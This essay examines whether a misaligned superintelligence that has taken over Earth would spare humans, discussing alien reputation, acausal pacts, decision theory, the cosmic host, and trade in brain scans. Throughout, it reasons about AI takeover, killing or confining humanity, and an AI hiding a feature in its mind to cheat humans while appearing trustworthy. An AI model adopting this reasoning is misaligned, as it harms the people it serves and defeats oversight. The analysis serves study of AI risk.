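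Aliens would find it harder to check how an AI treated its rivals than how it treated its makers. Every misaligned AI had makers, so aliens can always ask what became of them, but many AIs will never have had a rival because nobody built one. When aliens meet an AI in sole control of its territory, they can't tell whether it killed a rival, prevented one from being built or happened never to have one. If the AI has kept its makers under guard, aliens may guess that it wanted to stop them from building a rival. An AI that had shared its galaxies with a rival could present that rival as a witness, but it might control what the witness says. Aliens would probably have to inspect both minds to be sure, and that inspection might make the testimony unnecessary.

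Beings running our world as a simulation could see everything the AI did, so verification would not be a problem. According to the LessWrong argument, an AI might behave well in case it is being tested in such a simulation. But the testers might equally be selecting for ruthlessness, so with them, too, the case for behaving well depends on whether *dg* is larger than *eh*.

### What would a good record prove?

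Aliens may learn little even from a record that nobody doubts. If preserving humans takes so few resources that nearly every AI would do it for show, aliens can't conclude much about a particular AI that does it. This point is accepted in the LessWrong argument, along with a possible solution, which is for an AI to be far more generous than it needs to be, like a philanthropist who gives away much more than a token sum.

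However, generosity would not distinguish honest AIs from dishonest ones unless honest AIs found it easier to be generous. An AI that intends to betray its neighbours gains at least as much from their trust as an honest one does, so it should be willing to give just as much to win it. Great generosity would mainly show that an AI was rich and patient. Patience matters because patient agents have more to lose by ruining their reputations, but aliens could already infer it from the AI's planning for hundreds of millions of years.

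Sparing humans could still be worthwhile, because killing them might badly damage an AI's reputation even if sparing them does little to improve it. Suppose aliens initially think that half of all AIs are trustworthy. The table shows what they should conclude about an AI from how it treated its makers, in a universe where most AIs spare their makers and in one where most don't.

| | Most AIs spare their makers | Most AIs kill their makers |
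|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AIs that spare them | 99% | 10% |
| Untrustworthy AIs that spare them | 95% | 5% |
| **Chance that an AI is trustworthy if it spared them** | **51%** | **67%** |
| **Chance that an AI is trustworthy if it killed them** | **17%** | **49%** |

In the first universe, sparing its makers barely improves an AI's standing, but killing them ruins it. Kreps and Wilson's chain is in much the same position early in the game. Weak and strong chains both fight, so firms learn nothing from a price war, but a single peaceful response reveals that the chain is weak. Kreps and Wilson observe that a reputation seems more powerful when it is easier to destroy. In the second universe, AIs kill their makers so often that doing so hardly counts against them.

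AIs have more reason to show restraint if aliens expect it than if they don't, so either pattern could sustain itself. Milgrom and Roberts find something similar when the supply of local firms never runs out. It is then stable for the chain to fight every firm, to fight none, or to follow any of uncountably many patterns in between. An AI on Earth that had never observed any aliens would have to guess which pattern held in the universe.

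The argument also assumes that how an AI treats the weak is evidence of how it will treat its equals. This is often a fair assumption about people, for reasons Soares and Yudkowsky give in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Keeping promises is useful to people who will deal with each other again, but natural selection could not easily produce genes that made us honest only when our reputations were at stake. A general distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve. As a result, people sometimes keep their word when they gain nothing by it, and someone who cheats a stranger may well cheat a friend, because the same feelings govern how they treat both.

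Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that training would give an AI the same shortcut. They expect a superintelligence to keep promises only when doing so serves its goals, for instance when the other side can tell whether it is the kind of agent that keeps them. If they are right, an AI that betrays humans has shown only that humans couldn't stop it. Aliens who could stop it or read its intentions would have little reason to worry.

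Some historical cases support this. European powers broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist, and drove them off land that the treaties had guaranteed. The damage the Europeans expected to their reputations wasn't enough to stop them. Soares and Yudkowsky point out that these countries had no spotless reputation to lose, and that they saw themselves as being in the last round of their dealings with the tribes. The East India Company backed the military commander Mir Jafar's bid to rule Bengal, and was soon ruling Bengal itself. However, Soares and Yudkowsky add that plenty of rulers have generously rewarded their supporters, even foreign ones.

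Some aliens would have more reason than others to care how the weak are treated, because they might be weak themselves. Hanson and colleagues estimate that one grabby civilisation may end up with 300 times as many galaxies as another. A small civilisation with a huge neighbour would very much want to know how that neighbour treats those who can't resist it. Unfortunately for humans, small civilisations would usually have the least to offer an AI in return for treating the weak well.

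If aliens can inspect an AI's mind and see how it will treat them, they don't need to infer this from what happened to humans. The response in the LessWrong argument is that opening one's mind to a stranger is dangerous, because the stranger may be more advanced or more deceptive and could learn the AI's abilities and weaknesses. A living human population is evidence that the AI can show without exposing its mind. This is a reasonable point about early contact, when neither side knows how strong the other is, but it is weaker if the two sides can agree on a program that reports only their goals, as Miller and colleagues propose.

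Inspection would have the opposite effect on aliens who cared about humans for their own sake. An alien AI that shared its makers' horror at the killing of a parent species would care about the killing itself, rather than what it suggested about the AI responsible. If the alien AI could read the other AI's memories, the other AI would find it almost impossible to fake its history. An AI that expects its mind to be inspected should therefore worry less about aliens who want a reliable partner and more about aliens who want justice.

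### Bargaining only with equals

An AI that wants fair treatment from stronger aliens need not treat weaker beings fairly to be consistent. It could instead apply a peers-only policy, which favours agents that are already strong, to everyone it meets.

In Scott Alexander's story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, AIs agree to spare any species that might one day build another AI. A reader called Loquat, commenting below the story on Slate Star Codex in 2017, thought this would look ludicrous to an outsider. Loquat argued that a sensible AI would make peace with any AIs it met and conquer every species that had not yet built one. Loquat's reasons were that an AI considering such an agreement already exists, whatever it does, and that an AI whose makers were destroyed before they could build it is no threat to anyone. Loquat called this the "market collusion" theory of AI, after the way established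 firms may agree among themselves to keep newcomers out.

Aliens who learned that an AI had confined its makers to prevent rivals need not conclude that it would betray them, since they would be strong enough for the AI to bargain with. They might even be pleased, because a new superintelligence inside the AI's territory might refuse to respect a border agreement or try to take alien galaxies. Established civilisations would then share an interest in preventing newcomers, and *e* could be larger than *d* where rivals are concerned. The same aliens might still prefer an AI that had spared its makers, and an AI could satisfy both preferences by confining humans.

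Another reader proposed the harsher rule of murdering every younger AI and every species that might produce one. The reader joked that if nobody has murdered you yet, you must be the oldest. Someone replied that an older and stronger AI might still be on its way. An AI committed to killing younger AIs would also have to fight neighbours that were slightly younger but just as powerful, and the peers-only policy avoids those wars.

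Its weak point is what happens when a partner loses power. Aliens who signed a treaty for billions of years would want to know whether the AI would honour it if they later became weak. How the AI had treated humans might be informative after all, because humans were once the stronger side. If the AI made them promises while they could still shut it down, then broke those promises after it took over, aliens could infer that it keeps agreements only while the balance of power lasts. The AI might answer that it was a different agent when it made the promises. Soares and Yudkowsky note that most adults don't feel bound by what they promised at the age of four, and they think that a weak AI may be unable to bind the superintelligence it becomes. Aliens would have to decide whether to believe that excuse, and whether the AI might change again and disown its promises to them.

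Loquat also questioned whether anyone would punish an AI for conquering weaker species. War is dangerous and uses up resources, and an AI that has been conquering its neighbours may have more of them than its punisher. The benefits would go mostly to AIs that don't exist yet and would compete with the punisher if they did. The punisher's own makers might object to the war and try to shut it down. Excluding an offender from trade would be safer than fighting it, but the aliens would lose the trade as well. This suggests that *d* is low, unless aliens have some further reason to punish.

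If a few aliens really do like punishing AIs that killed their makers, Kreps and Wilson's result suggests that others could gain by imitating them, and that even a small doubt about which aliens were which might deter offenders. But the result depends on each firm in the chain-store game seeing what happened to the firms before it. An AI on Earth would decide what to do about humans within years or decades of taking power, before seeing any alien punish anyone, so it would have to predict alien punishment from reasoning alone.

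## Could an AI be bound by a pact with civilisations it has never met?

Some theorists think an AI on Earth could reach an agreement with aliens by reasoning alone. They call this acausal cooperation. The agents cannot communicate, so each acts on its prediction of the other or on their similarity.

Scott Alexander explains the idea in *The Hour I First Believed*. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma sit in separate rooms, and each has a perfect simulation of the other's brain. The first player thinks of an offer. The second sees the offer in her simulation and thinks "I accept", which the first then sees in his. Each can also check that the other will keep the deal, so they both cooperate without exchanging a message.

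According to *acausal normalcy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agents could avoid endlessly nested simulations by writing arguments or proofs about each other, much as two FairBots do. But FairBots can read each other's code, while an AI on Earth would have no access to an alien's. It would have to work out what a typical alien superintelligence is like and hope that typical ones reach matching conclusions about it.

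### The pact in Alexander's story

*The Demiurge's Older Brother* imagines such a negotiation. More than two billion years ago, a superintelligence wakes near the centre of a galaxy with the goal of maximising a variable called A. It calculates that it is almost certainly not the first of its kind, and that an AI even a few days older would have an unbeatable lead. It could never win a war against such an AI, but in a few thousand years it could build weapons destructive enough to extract some concessions when it surrendered. Instead of waiting, it simulates the older AI it fears and negotiates with the simulation.

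The simulated Older Brother answers that it was frightened too when it woke, because it couldn't know that it was the oldest. It describes two stars a thousand light years apart, each with a civilisation at about the same stage. When an AI wakes at one star, it may be the first. But the other star may have produced an AI in the last thousand years, with the news yet to arrive, in which case the newcomer is doomed. Neither AI can tell whether it is the first, so both gain by adopting the rule that whichever is stronger will protect the other's values as long as this isn't too inconvenient. They might merge their goals in a values handshake, or the stronger might leave the weaker alone in its own star system.

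Older Brother also asks the newcomer to spare any biological species that might one day build an AI, because Older Brother can't promote its values if it never exists. The newcomer refuses, arguing that beings who don't exist have no leverage. Older Brother replies that if it does exist, it will destroy any AI that hasn't made this promise. The newcomer gives in, and also agrees to send no signals or probes into those species' star systems and to hide its engineering from them.

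In the story's last scene, set in 2114, a man asks humanity's AI why nobody has found aliens. The AI answers that it was responsible, although it is only sixty years old. Older AIs had predicted what it would demand and kept away from Earth for billions of years. This gives Vinding's quiet rulers a reason to stay silent. One reader inferred that signatories to the pact might even stop a young species from destroying itself, in case another AI had secretly caused the disaster.

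If an AI had taken over Earth and humans had already built a second superintelligence, the original promise would cover that rival, since an AI joining the pact agrees to make terms with all existing superintelligences. If humans hadn't built one, only the clause about unborn AIs would help. It would oblige the first AI to leave people free to build its rival, so confining them would break the pact, as would killing them. The pact's wording covers the makers of any potential superintelligence, but the clause exists to give each species time to produce its AI. An AI looking for a way out could argue that humans have already produced theirs.

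### What is the insurance worth?

The pact works like insurance against being the weaker side. Suppose two AIs are equally likely to be the stronger, and there are 100 galaxies. Without a pact, the stronger AI takes them all without a fight. One kind of AI values every galaxy equally. Another has diminishing returns to resources, which we can represent by the square root of the number of galaxies it holds, so four galaxies are worth only twice as much as one.

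| Agreement | Galaxies for the stronger and weaker AI | Average value if every galaxy counts equally | Average value with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pact | 100 and 0 | 50 | 5.0 |
| Weaker AI keeps one galaxy | 99 and 1 | 50 | 5.5 |
| Weaker AI keeps a quarter | 75 and 25 | 50 | 6.8 |
| Equal split | 50 and 50 | 50 | 7.1 |

An AI with diminishing returns does much better with the pact. Without the pact, a gamble on winning everything is worth no more to the AI than a guaranteed 25 galaxies. Even the promise of a single galaxy gives it more than a fifth of the benefit of an equal split.

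For an AI that values every galaxy equally, the average is the same in every row, as a reader called aphyer pointed out in the comments on the story. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would rather have a 50.001 per cent chance of the whole universe than half of it for certain. It would therefore reject the pact if upholding it used any resources, or if the AI had the slightest reason to think itself the stronger side. Another reader pointed out that some AIs may best achieve their goals by wrecking a region of space and dying in the process, so a promise of survival would matter little to them.

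A paperclip AI could still gain from a pact that avoided a destructive war, but it has that reason to settle only with an opponent that can fight back. Humans who haven't built their AI yet can't fight back, so the clause protecting them has no value to a paperclip AI as insurance.

### Three ways to count the consequences

Diminishing returns aren't enough to make an AI keep the bargain. Like insurance, the bargain is attractive before the outcome is known, but by the time the AI decides what to do about humans, it already knows that it came first on Earth. Whether it should keep the bargain anyway depends on its decision theory, the rule by which it works out what follows from a choice.

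Philosophers compare decision theories using Newcomb's problem. A predictor shows you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and you must decide whether to take only the closed box or both. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both.

Under causal decision theory, only the effects of your action matter. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, so you gain $1,000 by taking both boxes. An AI that reasoned like this would ignore pacts with civilisations it had never met, because nothing it does now can change what they have already decided. It would show restraint only if aliens might later find out and respond, so the earlier calculation about reputation would still apply.

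Under evidential decision theory, you choose the action you would be happiest to learn you had taken. In Newcomb's problem, people who take only the closed box usually find the million, so you should do the same. With these prizes, that holds as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. An AI that reasoned like this would treat its own choice as evidence about similar AIs elsewhere, so if it let a rival arise, it would conclude that they probably do too.

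An AI that cares about the number of paperclips in the whole universe would gain nothing from a pact to share with its rivals. Suppose there are a thousand regions of the universe. In half of them a paperclip AI comes to power first and can prevent a staple AI from arising, and in the other half the staple AI comes first. If they all prevent their rivals, paperclips get 500 regions. If they all give their rivals a quarter, paperclips get 375 regions' worth where the paperclip AI came first and 125 where it came second, which is 500 again. If all the paperclip AIs share but only half the staple AIs do, the total falls to about 438. The pact doesn't help even if each extra paperclip matters less to the AI than the last, because with so many regions the total is nearly certain either way. To gain from the pact, the AI would have to care separately about how each region turns out.

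Under functional decision theory, which Soares and Yudkowsky developed, you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it occurs, including inside a predictor's model of you. In Newcomb's problem, you therefore take only the closed box, because the predictor's model then makes the same choice. Under updateless decision theory, which is closely related, you follow the policy you would have chosen before learning which situation you were in.

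Alexander illustrates this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. God tells you he tossed a coin, it came up heads, and he would like $5 from you. If it had come up tails, he would have given you $1 million, but only if he had predicted you would hand over the $5 on heads. Paying now only loses you money, but before the toss, a policy of paying was worth almost $500,000 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

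Suppose two AIs with diminishing returns are equally likely to come first on Earth. Before either knows which came first, a policy of leaving the other a quarter is worth 6.8 to each in the table's units, compared with 5 for taking everything. Once one of them knows it came first, sharing reduces the value it gets from 10 to 8.7. A causal reasoner would then keep everything, while an updateless one would share if it were confident that the other would have done the same.

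One reader of an argument by Soares hoped that an AI might reason as if it didn't yet know what goals it would have. Such an AI would give some weight to human values, since it might have ended up with them. Another reader doubted that any AI would choose to reason this way. By the time it could consider the question, it would already know that it wanted, say, paperclips, and it would expect fewer of them if it changed how it reasoned.

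### Can beings who don't exist make demands?

Older Brother anticipates Loquat's objection that an AI considering the pact already exists. It cites Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are stranded in the desert, and a driver who reads faces perfectly will take you to town only if you will pay her when you get there. Once there, you gain nothing by paying, but if you reason that way, she will see it in your face and leave you in the desert.

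A reader called Chevron tried to apply the same logic to the pact, arguing that if an AI were the kind that destroys young species, older AIs would have foreseen this and destroyed its makers. But Chevron then noticed that an AI thinking about the pact knows of its own existence, and so "can already see the money in the box". Causal and evidential reasoners would take the thousand as well, since they already have the million.

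Whether an updateless AI would keep the pact depends on how likely it is that someone spared Earth because of what they predicted its AI would do. Let *m* be that probability, as the AI would have judged it before knowing that it would exist. Suppose that keeping the pact means giving a rival a share *s* of everything. An AI with a policy of keeping the pact always exists and gets 1 − *s*, while an AI with a policy of breaking it gets everything with probability 1 − *m* and otherwise never exists. If the AI values every galaxy equally, keeping the pact is better when *m* is greater than *s*.

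To justify giving a rival a quarter, then, the AI would have to think it at least 25 per cent likely that it owed its existence to a prediction. That seems far too high. In Hanson's model, aliens haven't disturbed Earth because none have arrived yet, not because they chose to spare us. Any civilisation that could have destroyed us would also be close and powerful, and would leave an AI from Earth less room to expand. If the AI could expect only a tenth as much territory in that case, *m* would have to exceed 77 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the older civilisation would make the offer. If that civilisation valued every galaxy equally, it would have had no reason to, because it would have had no use for the insurance.

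Sparing humans is much easier to justify this way. If it would take two billionths of everything, *m* has to be only about 20 in a billion, even with the smaller territory. But this helps humans only if the older civilisation wanted the AI to keep its makers alive. If that civilisation wanted humans to be free to build other AIs, confining them wouldn't meet its terms.

Older Brother threatens to destroy anyone who refuses, rather than relying on gratitude. Another reader, deciusbrutus, replied that no sane AI would let another keep expanding if it knew the other had committed itself to this. Soares objects more generally to threats, which he defines as commitments to harm someone at your own expense to change their behaviour. He argues that an agent that gives in to threats invites more of them, whereas nobody gains by threatening an agent that reliably ignores them.

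His objection seems strong here, since Older Brother would have to fight a war on behalf of beings who might never exist. The threat would be even weaker on Earth, because a rival that the first AI prevents from existing cannot carry it out. Some alien civilisation would have to punish the first AI on behalf of a rival it had never met.

### Good's golden rule

Older Brother's demand resembles the moral rule that you should treat your inferiors as you would have your superiors treat you. People usually credit this rule to I. J. Good, the British mathematician who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Most readers know it from *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, which calls it Good's "Meta-Golden Rule". Vinge admired the idea but admitted that its game-theoretic payoff was hard to spell out.

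He clearly remembered hearing the rule in the 1960s, but he couldn't find where Good had published it. Good contributed a paper called "The human preserve" to a symposium on extraterrestrial life in May 1964, and wrote "Life outside the earth" for the magazine *The Listener* in June 1965. Either is a plausible source, but the origin remains uncertain. Good returned to the subject in *The Chief Entities* (1980), where he remarked that his speculations had an ancient ring, since people once thought that life beyond Earth consisted of gods and angels.

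Alexander's pact offers the benefit that Vinge found hard to find. If almost every civilisation is stronger than some and weaker than others, each might gain if all showed mercy to the weaker. But a selfish AI benefits from showing mercy only if the way stronger civilisations treat it depends on how it treats those weaker than itself.

Soares thinks people often overlook that condition. They hear that agents using functional decision theory can cooperate without communicating, and conclude that such agents are nice. He answers with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor puts the million in the box whatever the agent is going to do. Such an agent then takes both boxes. It also betrays a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will cooperate regardless. Humans who can't check an AI's promises are in the same position as the rock, however well superintelligences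 cooperate with one another.

Soares does allow an exception. If most of the agents an AI expects to meet will cooperate only with those who are kind to rocks, and they can tell who is, then the AI should be kind to rocks too. With the payoffs from the earlier disarmament game, an AI that disarms for everyone gets 3 each time. If it attacks the helpless, it gets 4 from them but only 1 from partners who insist on kindness. Disarming for everyone therefore has the higher average payoff if more than a third of the agents it meets insist on kindness.

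That calculation assumes that every encounter is worth the same. Soares argues that wealth matters, not the number of partners. An AI that could keep half of the reachable universe by betraying humans would need aliens to offer it at least as much for behaving well, and he doubts that all of them together would. He also suspects that few aliens care how an AI treats humans, whom he likens to rocks. An AI could also cheat humans and remain a reliable partner for aliens by giving its mind a hidden feature that any superintelligence would spot and any human would miss, then keeping its word only to those who had spotted it.

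Ryan Greenblatt accepted several of these points but thought they didn't settle the question that matters most for human survival. Much of Soares's argument is about whether an AI would give humans half of the universe. Greenblatt thought it somewhat likely that an AI would use between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources to satisfy the people alive when it takes over. If the AI could eventually own ten million galaxies, even a trillionth would be about a million stars. Soares says that a star system is much easier to get than half the universe, though he still expects the AI to turn it into paperclips.

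The two positions are closer than they look. Soares's argument against large shares is convincing, because nobody seems to have both the resources and the motive to offer enough in return. His argument is weaker against tiny concessions, which an AI might make for even a remote chance of getting something back. But a millionth would not satisfy a rival AI built on Earth that wanted a quarter.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

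Older Brother makes up its terms as it goes along, but advanced civilisations might have had a very long time to settle on common rules. Bostrom, the philosopher best known for the book *Superintelligence*, explores this possibility in a draft paper, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). The "cosmic host" is his term for the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be galaxy-spanning civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or beings who run our world as a simulation.

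Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, mainly because the universe may be infinite, one of many, or a simulation. But he thinks it is far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains other civilisations. Most of the host might therefore be forever out of an AI's reach.

Bostrom suggests that rules might develop among civilisations that never meet, either because their preferences converge as they mature or because they model one another's choices and adjust their own. The host could also influence places it doesn't control. Suppose that distant civilisations predict how an AI on Earth will behave, and make paperclips in their own territory only if they predict that it will follow the rules. An AI that wanted paperclips and could work this out would have a reason to follow the rules as its side of a trade, even though it could never observe the other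 civilisations or the paperclips they made.

Bostrom thinks humans would have both moral and prudential reasons to respect the host's norms, as a guest has for following the rules of the house. A misaligned AI might not care about the moral reasons, and the prudential ones may not last. Bostrom notes that some of them could depend on an uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation no longer has. Similarly, an AI that follows the norms as insurance against being weak would lose that reason if it learned that it was strong. Unless the AI is updateless, it may lose interest in the norms at about the time it becomes able to discover them.

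Bostrom thinks the host may care less about a new AI's particular goals than about how cooperative it is, which depends partly on its decision theory and partly on how easily its goals can be satisfied with limited resources. Human values seem fairly easy to satisfy in this sense, since most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. An AI with similar preferences has little reason to fight its neighbours for more space, and it also benefits from Alexander's pact. The host might therefore prefer such AIs as neighbours. Bostrom suggests that giving an AI an easily satisfied goal could be technically simpler than aligning it fully with what humans want.

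The host wouldn't necessarily side with humanity, however. If failed attempts at alignment tend to produce AIs with competing, resource-hungry goals, Bostrom thinks the host may prefer that we succeed. But if they all produce the same goal, and the host consists mostly of AIs that have it, the host may prefer that we fail.

His reasoning could also apply to Earth-born rivals. If a greedy AI had taken over Earth, the host might like humans to build a more modest one that could take some of the greedy AI's territory. If the first AI was modest, the host would want it to stop humans from building a greedy one. Under norms based on these preferences, whether a possible AI was protected would depend on how greedy it would be, whereas Older Brother's clause protects them all.

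The norms would also depend on who has the most say. Bostrom mentions several possibilities, including one vote for each civilisation, votes in proportion to energy, and extra votes for earlier arrivals. Established powers with extra votes might well choose the peers-only policy. An AI that had never heard from any of these civilisations would have to guess which system was in use. If it guessed wrong, it could give away galaxies to please a host that wanted it to keep rivals out.

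### Tests on language models

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than people at working out what the cosmic norms are and why it should follow them. Nobody can test that yet, but *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi* (2026) reports experiments on how existing language models respond to the idea. In the title, "asi" stands for artificial superintelligence and "ecl" for evidential cooperation in large worlds, which is cooperation based on the kind of evidential reasoning described above.

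The experimenter used language models to write 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each one, the model under test had to choose between putting human welfare first, reducing suffering, and following the preferences of the cosmic host. It answered once without special instructions and once with a "constitution", a document describing the values it should act on.

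To produce the constitutions, the experimenter started from 37 clauses modelled on an early set of principles from Anthropic. Six simulated delegates proposed changes to each clause. According to the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, five represented Kantian, consequentialist, contractualist, virtue-ethical and Kyoto School views, and the sixth represented the cosmic host. One version of the final document treated the host's existence as 10 per cent likely, and another as 90 per cent.

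Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro put the cosmic option first in 18 per cent of its answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so in 3 to 7 per cent and generally favoured human welfare. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 5.4 did so in 0 to 11 per cent and favoured reducing suffering. The 90 per cent constitution raised Gemini 3 Pro's figure by 17 percentage points, but Opus 4.6's by only 3. GPT-5.1 chose the cosmic option less often with this constitution than without one.

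The experimenter also tried a constitution that never mentioned aliens or simulations and contained only principles for choosing policies, inspired by updateless decision theory. This moved Gemini 3 Pro further, by 25 points. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, moved by 26 points under this constitution and by 12 under the one about the cosmic host. This suggests that talk of aliens wasn't the only cause of the shifts. However, the shorter constitution also left out a rule that gave priority to preventing severe suffering, which could explain part of the difference.

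That rule mattered in a scenario called the Empathy Engine, where several models switched from the cosmic option to reducing suffering after reading the 90 per cent constitution. A version of the Chinese model Qwen 3 that reasons at length before answering justified the switch by arguing that if similar agents everywhere accepted suffering as collateral damage, they would destroy the basis for cosmic cooperation. The version without extended reasoning stayed with the cosmic option.

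On a separate set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, the 90 per cent constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro 29 points towards evidential answers, Opus 4.5 by 12 and GPT-5.1 by 6. Opus 4.5's cosmic choices rose by only 4 points, so its shift towards evidential reasoning came with little added support for the cosmic host. In a long conversation between two copies of the older Claude Opus 4.1, the copy meant to be more sympathetic to the host had essentially conceded to the critic after about twenty turns.

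The samples are small. With 30 scenarios run three times each, a 3-point shift is about three answers out of 90. Language models wrote the scenarios and most of the constitutions, so the results may partly reflect stories and phrases the models share. The experimenter acknowledges that it is hard to tell real reasoning from pattern-matching.

Even a large and careful version of the study would show little about a superintelligence that had taken over Earth. The models were following a document they had been given, in invented situations where they had nothing to lose, and none of the options measured whether they would tolerate a rival. A misaligned superintelligence would start from its own goals and ask what it would gain by following a cosmic norm before giving up galaxies to do so.

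## Would aliens pay an AI to keep humans, or records of them?

Aliens could also influence an AI by buying something from it. Some may care about other species, and others may want to study them. If they would trade galaxies or computing power for humans, even an AI that wants only paperclips might get more paperclips by keeping some humans alive than by killing everyone. The AI wouldn't need to care about people or its reputation, or follow an unusual decision theory. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Carl Shulman mentioned trade and scientific value as reasons for an indifferent AI to keep people alive. The AI profits only if the expected payment is larger than what it gives up by keeping them.

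### How much would the AI give up?

Greenblatt writes in notes for Redwood Research that an AI that holds all power would kill people mostly as a by-product of industrial growth, for instance by boiling the oceans. He suggests in the comments that the AI could avoid this by industrialising at full speed until it can build shelters, pausing to get everyone inside, and then carrying on. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

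Leaving the Earth habitable would take more resources than sheltering people, because the AI would have to do more of its early building in space. Greenblatt still expects this to take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping people only as uploads, digital copies of their minds that can run on a computer, might take a trillionth.

By the earlier formula, with neighbours a billion years away, losing a billionth corresponds to a delay of eight months, but losing a trillionth corresponds to less than six hours, which leaves little time to scan eight billion people. A reader called Raemon questioned the gap between the two figures for a different reason. He expected storing people to take far less than a thousandth of the resources needed to look after them for countless generations. Greenblatt replied that the AI loses most from the early delay and little from looking after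 people in the long run. It has to round people up either to shelter or to scan them, so he thought the two delays were comparable. If so, the AI would save much less by uploading people than his original figures suggest.

Keeping humans alive would take little of an AI's resources. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), puts the Earth's share of the sun's light at 4.5 parts in ten billion. A commenter on *on eating the sun*, a LessWrong post about dismantling the sun, thinks an AI could light the Earth artificially with less than a billionth of the sun's output. An AI with ten million galaxies like ours would have about a billion billion stars, so giving humans a whole star would use only about a billionth of a billionth of them.

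### Where Greenblatt's death toll comes from

Greenblatt expects about half of the people alive at an AI takeover to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent. He calls his notes on how he reached these numbers low-effort and very speculative.

| Cause | How many people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share die | 15% |
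| The AI wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The AI kills people to win power or keep it | About a quarter of people, on average | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the average death toll is about half of all people.

His estimate for industrial expansion starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive isn't enough, because the AI might be too impatient to accept any delay, might be racing other AIs, or might never act on the motive, as human organisations rarely act on their smallest priorities. That leaves a chance of about 70 per cent that people survive the expansion, which he raises to 75 because the AI might care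 about them much more or might not want to expand quickly.

The 85 per cent depends heavily on trade. Greenblatt told a reader that his guess was 60 per cent trade and 40 per cent the AI's own kindness. He later gave a 35 per cent chance that an AI would itself care enough to use more than a ten-billionth of its resources to keep people alive. He gave a 75 per cent chance that trade would give it a reason to use that much, provided that it cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for some other outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be 84 per cent. Without trade it would be 35 per cent, and people's chance of surviving the expansion would be only about 28 per cent, because Greenblatt allows for slight motives failing to save them.

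Greenblatt's "trade" includes sales to aliens the AI meets, acausal deals, and the possibility that someone is testing the AI in a simulation. He gives no separate figure for the aliens it meets. Trade would also do little to prevent the other two causes of death in the table, since he thinks a slight motive to keep people alive would rarely stop an AI that wanted them dead or gained power by killing them. He later became slightly more pessimistic and raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35 per cent.

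### Is being sold a way of surviving?

Soares agreed in 2023 that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. He still counts this as death, because he expects the AI to destroy everyone's bodies. He wrote that people who ask why an AI would kill us want to know why it wouldn't leave us alone, not whether aliens might pay to put us in a zoo.

Replying to Greenblatt's notes in 2025, Soares was sceptical of giving such a specific outcome a probability above 50 per cent. He also asked what survival would mean if the AI sold several copies of you, if you first woke up in an alien zoo billions of years from now, or if the aliens distorted your mind before restoring it. He didn't think the possibility merited a caveat when warning people about the basic danger. Yudkowsky does sometimes add one, and a commenter on his essay quotes him as mentioning the possibility of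 "being stored and sold to aliens a billion years later".

Shulman objected to leaving such possibilities out. He argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the galaxies, so telling them they will almost certainly die is misleading if it isn't true. Another reader thought life in an alien zoo was much the same as being left alone by an AI that had taken the rest of the universe.

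Greenblatt counts an upload that nobody ever runs as dead. But running a few would take so few resources that he expects it to happen if anyone has any motive to do it. He doesn't count uploading as death if the person agrees to it, or would be fine with it after reflection. One reader replied that many religious people would rather die than be uploaded and traded to aliens.

Soares seems right that a warning about AI takeover can leave out this possibility, since everyone on Earth would be gone either way and nobody would be revived for hundreds of millions of years. But someone who considers a faithful copy of her mind to be herself has good reason to care whether the AI keeps the scans.

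### What would the customers want?

In *AI 2027* (2025), an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, the AI kills humanity with biological weapons, and its robots then scan the victims' brains and store copies for study or revival. It also breeds human-like creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves, and they sit in offices approving of its work. It expects no aliens within fifty million light years of our galaxy. The scenario is fiction, but it shows how an AI could kill everyone and still have something to sell to aliens.

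The records would take up very little room. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) cites estimates of hundreds of terabytes for the information in a human brain, give or take a factor of ten, and notes that current DNA storage holds hundreds of petabytes per gram. At that density, each person's record would need about a milligram of DNA, and all of humanity's would need about eight tonnes. The AI could keep a full set in every galaxy it reached and replace damaged copies from the others.

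Portability could matter to distant buyers. The same paper calculates that if a civilisation expands at about 26 per cent of light speed and no neighbour stops it earlier, half of its final territory will be too far away for a signal ever to reach home. A buyer that far out could never send for people on Earth, but the AI's probes could have brought scans of them.

| Product | Likely buyers | Do people go on living? |
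|---|---|---|
| Living humans | Aliens who respect what people want for themselves | Yes |
| Running uploads | Aliens who care about minds but not bodies | In digital form |
| Stored brain scans | Scientists, collectors, and altruists who would revive people | Only if a buyer revives them |
| Genomes and historical records | Scientists | No |

Raemon argued that stored scans would attract the widest range of buyers. Altruists could revive the people, and some might prefer untouched copies to descendants stunted by millions of years in poor conditions. Aliens who just wanted an interesting zoo could bid the price up. The AI would lose only buyers who insisted on original humans who had never stopped living, which Raemon thought was a strangely specific thing to care about.

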